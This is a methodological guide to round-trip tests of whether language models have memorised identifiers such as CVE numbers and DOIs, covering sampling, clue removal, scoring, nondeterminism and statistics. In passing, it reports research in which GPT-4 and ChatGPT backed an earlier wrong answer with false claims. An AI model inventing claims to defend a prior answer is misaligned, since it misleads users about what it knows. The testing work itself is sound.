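| Name the identifier of this record | Records the model wrote for unassigned identifiers | How often an invented record leads back to its number with nothing learned |
| Does this identifier exist? | Real and unassigned identifiers, mixed | Whether the model can tell them apart |

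### Choosing the records

The sample should contain the same number of records, say 100, from each of several groups, ordered from frequent to rare by how often their identifiers appeared in the training text. Outsiders usually can't count these appearances, so they have to use a proxy. This could be the number of web pages that mention a CVE number, the number of citations a paper has, or the number of annotations that use a Gene Ontology term.

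The groups matter because a consistent answer is far more trustworthy for well-known records than for obscure ones. They also make the round trip more informative. A tester can't learn much from handing records back unless the model wrote some of them accurately, and ChatGPT hardly ever did so with a random sample.

If a test samples equally from groups of different sizes, the tester should weight each group's score by its share of the catalogue, because a plain average would be distorted. Suppose a model names 80 percent of the identifiers in a well-known group that makes up a tenth of the catalogue, and 5 percent in the rest. The plain average is 42.5 percent, but the model would name only 12.5 percent of the whole catalogue.

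It helps to add a group of records that appeared well after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned their identifiers. If it names more than a very few of them, the text probably still contains a clue, or the model can still use a tool.

The unassigned identifiers should have the same years and the same number of digits as the real ones. Otherwise the model could tell them apart by their form. The question about existence should cover both kinds in random order, because answers about only one kind don't show whether the model can distinguish them.

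### Checking the written records first

The tester should run the forward step and compare each written record with the true one before looking at any backward answers. For a CVE, a workable rule is to count a record as faithful if it names the right product, component and kind of flaw. The tester must fix the rule in advance, since someone who has seen the model recover the right CVE number may be tempted to read a vague description generously.

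Having two people rate the records independently can show how much the result depends on one person's judgement, but their raw agreement can be misleading. If each rater puts 95 percent of the records in the "totally different" category and 5 percent in a second category, they will agree about 90.5 percent of the time even if they choose which records go where at random (0.95² + 0.05²). Mixing in some reworded true records gives the raters a reason to read each record carefully.

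When a written record is unfaithful, the tester should also check whether it describes another vulnerability, because that vulnerability's number would then be the right answer.

The model may have seen the exact sentences of true advisories many times, which would give them an advantage over model-written ones apart from being true. To test for this, a person or a second model can reword some of the true advisories into the format of the model-written ones. If the model under test names the number for the original text but not for the reworded version, it was relying on familiar wording.

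A tester can save effort by first trying the forward step on a small scale. If the model writes almost no faithful records, even for well-known vulnerabilities, the full round trip will reveal little, and the tester can concentrate on the true records instead.

### Removing clues and allowing abstention

No record should contain its own identifier. For a GitHub advisory, the tester should remove the publication date, GitHub's own advisory number, the line with the CVE number and any web address that includes that number. A short script can search for anything in the format of a CVE number, but someone should also read a sample of the records. When the identifier is a DOI, the journal and year can reveal much of it. The tester should delete the same fields from the model-written records, or the two sets will differ in more than whether their records are true.

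Removing too much can leave a description that fits several vulnerabilities. The tester can find these cases by searching the database with the shortened text, then restore a detail or drop the record. Some clues to the year will remain, so it is best to count only a complete identifier as a match and to report separately how often the model got just the year right.

Both prompts should tell the model that it may answer "unknown" or "no such record". Abdullah and colleagues' prompts did not. The wording of this option should be the same in every condition, because differences could change how often the model answers.

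A cautious model may decline to answer even when it has learned the identifier. To check for this, the tester can repeat the question in a new session with an instruction to guess. If the guesses are right much more often than chance would allow, the model had learned some of the identifiers it declined to give. The results should list these guesses in a separate column.

### Why each question needs a fresh session

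Every forward step, backward step and paraphrase should start a new conversation. Otherwise, the input includes the model's earlier answers, so agreement may come from that text instead of from memory.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model can support an earlier wrong answer with a false claim. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that the models tended to answer before working them out. GPT-4 incorrectly answered that 9677 was not prime and supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 equals 9677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

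Overall, GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of its false supporting claims as false in a new session, and ChatGPT recognised 67 percent. The models had apparently made these claims to fit an answer they had already given. Zhang and colleagues chose questions to provoke this behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often it would happen with identifiers. But a model that has just invented a CVE number could defend it in the same way, and a tester would mistake the repetition for consistency.

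Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how seeing its earlier answer affects whether a model changes it. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and chose again. It changed its answer in 32.5 percent of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in 13.1 percent when they left it visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

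Models can also be biased toward changing their answers. Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. So if a model changes its answer after a tester asks "Are you sure?", the change may be a reaction to the challenge rather than a sign that the model was guessing.

A model's earlier answer can influence its later ones even when the tester switches to a different question in the same conversation. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, tested 22 open models on pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He inserted either "yes" or "no" as the model's answer to the first question and left everything else unchanged. The inserted word shifted the answer to the second question, towards the same answer for some pairs and away from it for others. A tester who asks for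 a paper's authors and then its DOI in one conversation could see a similar effect.

Rearranging the options is not enough either. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), researchers pressed a wrong answer on a model, then shuffled and relabeled the options. On questions from TruthfulQA, the model still chose the text of the wrong answer 54.8 percent of the time. It chose that answer's old letter 22.8 percent of the time, close to the 22.4 percent expected by chance, so it was following the content rather than the label.

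A chat app's memory feature may carry information from earlier conversations into a new one, so the tester should switch it off.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

A language model often produces different texts from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the text should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025, reports that a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

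The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, it calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects this order. Since batch size depends on how busy the server is, the same prompt can lead to slightly different probabilities at different times. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same.

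These differences change the chosen token only when the top two are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen2.5 model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 percent, and every change occurred where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. At that rate, about 2 percent of ten-token codes would change. Guessed digits probably produce more near-ties than learned ones, so guesses should change more often. The rate would depend on both the model and the server's load.

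The risk is greater when a model reasons at length before it answers, because an early change can change the reasoning that follows. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processors and batch sizes. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations, compared with less than 2 points for each of the two models that did not reason at length. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on these problems almost disappeared.

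Fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation, because a seed controls the random draws but not the numerical differences between batches (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one that slows the model by about 34 percent on average and also accepts a seed for each request. Users of a commercial service usually don't have this option.

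For every set of five paraphrases, the tester also sends the original prompt five times as a control. If answers to the identical prompts agree 90 percent of the time and answers to the paraphrases agree 70 percent of the time, the wording probably accounts for 20 points of the disagreement, and the other 10 would have occurred anyway. Without the control, all 30 points would look like an effect of wording.

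Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used the same idea when they ran each text alone twice before putting it in a batch. No choice changed between the two runs, so they could attribute later changes to batching. They also found that the effect can disappear at one text length and return at another, so a few identical answers in a trial run don't prove that a service is deterministic. Sending the two kinds of prompt in random order prevents a busy hour on the server from affecting only one of them.

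### Recording the model and its settings

The record of a test should include the model's full name and version, the date, the company that served the model, the complete prompts, the available tools and every setting the tester could change. A description such as "ChatGPT, April to June 2024" does not identify a model precisely enough for anyone to repeat the test.

Testers can no longer control some settings. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets the temperature to a value other than the default. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) add that users can't turn off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5. Testers can't run such models at temperature zero without reasoning, so they have to draw several answers at the default settings and compare them.

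Defaults can also change between versions. A request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Claude Opus 5. Reasoning can help a model recall facts it would otherwise miss, so a tester who upgrades the model without changing the program could mistake the effect of reasoning for newly learned identifiers. The record should also include the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons.

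Claude Opus 5 has filters that can refuse requests about cybersecurity, which complicates tests with CVE numbers. Anthropic offers an option that automatically passes refused requests to another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The tester should leave this option off, or some of the answers will come from a different model. The tester should also count filter refusals separately from "unknown" answers, because a filter refusal doesn't show whether the model recognised the record.

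Every raw answer is worth keeping, because the model may not remain available. For example, Anthropic planned to stop offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own service on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after the date in the model's full name.

### Checking that paraphrases keep the meaning

The safest paraphrases reword the instruction and keep the record unchanged. For example, "Which CVE number belongs to this advisory?" and "Name the CVE entry described below" can both precede the same text. The tester has to check each instruction only once and can then use it for every record.

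Rewording the record itself is a harder test of the model, but each new version needs its own check. Faghih and colleagues' automated filters and human review are a good example, but stricter checks leave fewer paraphrases. When the team also required a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to approve each paraphrase, the average number per mathematics question fell from 8.4 to 4.4. A tester who plans to use five per question should therefore generate many more.

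The tester can plant faulty paraphrases, such as one with a changed version number, to see whether the automated check catches them. For questions about identifiers, unlike ordinary questions, someone can also search the database using only the paraphrase. If the paraphrase fits more than one record, it has lost a necessary detail.

Synonyms should form a separate test. If a model gives the right code for "kidney development" but not for "nephrogenesis", it may never have learned that the two terms mean the same thing.

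### Scoring the answers

Before comparing answers, the tester should remove differences that don't matter, such as capitalization or a full stop after the identifier, and then check whether the identifiers match exactly. The tester should also decide, before seeing the results, how to score a response that lists several identifiers.

The most useful measure of consistency among several answers about one record is pairwise agreement, the share of all possible pairs that match. Althoubi applied this formula to wrong answers, but here it covers every answer that names an identifier. Five answers form ten pairs. If four answers are the same and one differs, six pairs match and the agreement is 0.6. If they split three to two, four pairs match (three in the larger group and one in the smaller) and the agreement is 0.4. Prediction invariance would be the same in both cases.

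Faghih and colleagues use a closely related measure of disagreement, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of answers with a given label. This formula also pairs each answer with itself, which lowers the result when there are few answers. For the split of four to one, it gives 0.32, while the share of pairs that differ is 0.4. The two measures converge as the number of answers grows, but their values are not comparable when there are only five.

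Five replies of "unknown" agree perfectly but do not show that the model has learned anything. A test should therefore calculate pairwise agreement only from the answers that name an identifier, and report the abstention rate alongside it. If fewer than two answers name an identifier, there is no pair to compare, so the score should be left blank.

Suppose a model answers five questions about the Jenkins flaw. It gives the correct CVE-2016-3722 twice, another flaw's number once, the non-existent CVE-2016-13580 once and "unknown" once.

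| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 1 of 5 answers | 20% |
| Pairwise agreement | 1 of 6 pairs of identifiers | 0.17 |
| Existence | 3 of 4 identifiers | 75% |
| Accuracy when it answers | 2 of 4 identifiers | 50% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 2 of 5 answers | 40% |

A single combined score would hide these differences. A model that abstains more often may be more accurate on the questions it answers but get fewer questions right overall, so the results should include both accuracy figures. They should also give every measure separately for each frequency group, along with the share of fully consistent answers that were right.

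### How often would answers match by chance?

Two answers can match because the model gives the same identifier for many different records. Suppose that one default identifier makes up 40 percent of a model's answers and that no other answer repeats. Answers about two unrelated records would then match 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). An agreement rate of 20 percent would be only slightly better than chance for this model, but far better than chance for a model whose answers never repeated across records.

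The tester can estimate this rate by shuffling. Suppose the model has answered a question about each of 100 records in two wordings. The tester leaves the answers to the first wording in place, randomly reassigns the answers to the second among the records, and counts the matches. The average number of matches over several thousand shuffles estimates chance agreement. The share of shuffles with at least as many matches as the real pairing shows how easily chance could explain the result. In the example with the default identifier, the average would be about 16 matches, and nearly all the shuffles would produce between 11 and 21.

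Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, used this method in a round-trip test of 19 models. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or phrase for that probability, such as "unlikely". In a separate query, they asked the model what number the phrase stood for. Each model completed 150 round trips. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25 points, so an average error has to be well below 25 to be evidence of consistency.

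They then randomly re-paired each model's final numbers with the original numbers 5,000 times. Mistral 7B had an average error of 27.0 points, and about 10 percent of the random pairings had an error at least as low, so its answers may not have depended on the original numbers. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had almost the same error, 26.3 points, but hardly any random pairings did as well, so its answers did depend on the original numbers. Even so, always answering 50 would have been more accurate.

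Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, so some could have passed by luck at the usual threshold of 5 percent. To correct for this, they divided the threshold by 19, which lowered it to about 0.26 percent. The same correction is sensible for anyone testing many models or many groups of records. If the tester asks about each record several times, the shuffle should keep all the answers about one record together, since they are not independent.

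Agreement above the shuffled level shows that the answers depend on the record, but not that the model has learned the identifiers. Suppose the model gives its default answer for the same 40 obscure records in both wordings. Those records alone produce 40 matches, far above the 16 expected by chance, even though the model has learned none of their identifiers. The tester should therefore list every identifier that the model gave for more than one record and recalculate the agreement without those answers.

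Chance matches are usually much rarer in a round trip, because every starting identifier is different. Abdullah and colleagues found one match in 100 attempts, and whether luck could explain it depends on the other 99 answers. If none of them was one of the 100 starting numbers, randomly shuffling the answers would return the matching answer to its own record only 1 percent of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. If the 100 answers were instead the 100 starting numbers in a different order, about 63 percent of shuffles would produce at least one match. The totals in the paper don't show which case is closer to the truth.

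Remaining clues also affect the calculation. The dates in ChatGPT's advisories usually matched the year in the CVE number, so a fair shuffle would swap answers only between records from the same year. If ten records, including the matching one, came from the same year, the chance of returning its answer to the right place would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100.

### How precise are the results?

A result from 100 records could have been higher or lower with a different 100. An exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 1 match in 100, the upper limit is 5.4 percent, the rate at which a tester would see one match or none only 2.5 percent of the time. The lower limit is 0.03 percent, the rate at which a tester would see one match or more only 2.5 percent of the time. Many statistics programs calculate these limits.

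| Result from Abdullah and colleagues | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 non-existent numbers detected | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 round trips returned to the original number | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 10 of 100 answers to invented advisories exist in the database | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 94 of 100 genuine advisories led to the right number | 87.4% to 97.8% |

The intervals for 1 percent and 94 percent are so far apart that the choice of records can't explain the difference. The interval for the 10 existing numbers is wide enough to include the rough chance rate of 11.5 percent, so that result gives no sign that ChatGPT did better or worse than random guessing.

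A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the genuine advisories still contained their CVE numbers, the 94 percent would measure copying, and testing more advisories would not fix that.

Small groups produce wide intervals. If a model gets 10 of 20 identifiers right, the interval runs from 27 to 73 percent, while 50 of 100 gives 40 to 60 percent. The number of faithful records can limit precision even more. If a model writes only five faithful records and names the right number for all of them, its true success rate on the backward step for such records could still be as low as 48 percent.

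When a test asks about each of 100 records five times, the answers about one record tend to resemble one another, so the 500 answers aren't independent. A simple solution is to score each record once, for example by whether all five answers matched, and calculate the confidence interval from those 100 scores.

### Interpreting each pattern

The table below applies to round trips that start from a real identifier. It assumes that tools were off, each step had its own session, and the tester compared the model's record with the true one. If the starting identifier is unassigned, any record the model writes is invented, and a return to the same number points to a remaining clue or chance.

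| Written record | Identifier named in the backward step | What this supports | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Same | The model has probably learned the association in both directions | Search the text for remaining clues and repeat with other wordings |
| Faithful | Different | The model knows the record from its identifier but can't reliably do the reverse, or the description fits several records | Look up the identifier it named, then offer a choice of similar identifiers |
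| Faithful | Abstained | The model can't recall the identifier from the record, or is too cautious to give it | Ask for a best guess in a new session |
| Unfaithful | Same | The model may have learned a false pairing, used a clue or matched by chance | Repeat both steps, shuffle the answers and search for published copies of the false pairing |
| Unfaithful | Different | The forward step failed, and the new identifier may even be right for what the model wrote | Compare the written record with the entry for the new identifier, then test the backward step on the true record |
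| Unfaithful | Abstained | The forward step failed, and abstaining may be the correct response to an invented record | Find out whether the model also abstains on the true record |
| None, because the model abstained | Not asked | The model can't recall the record, or is too cautious to write it | Compare its abstention rates for real and unassigned identifiers, then test the backward step on the true record |
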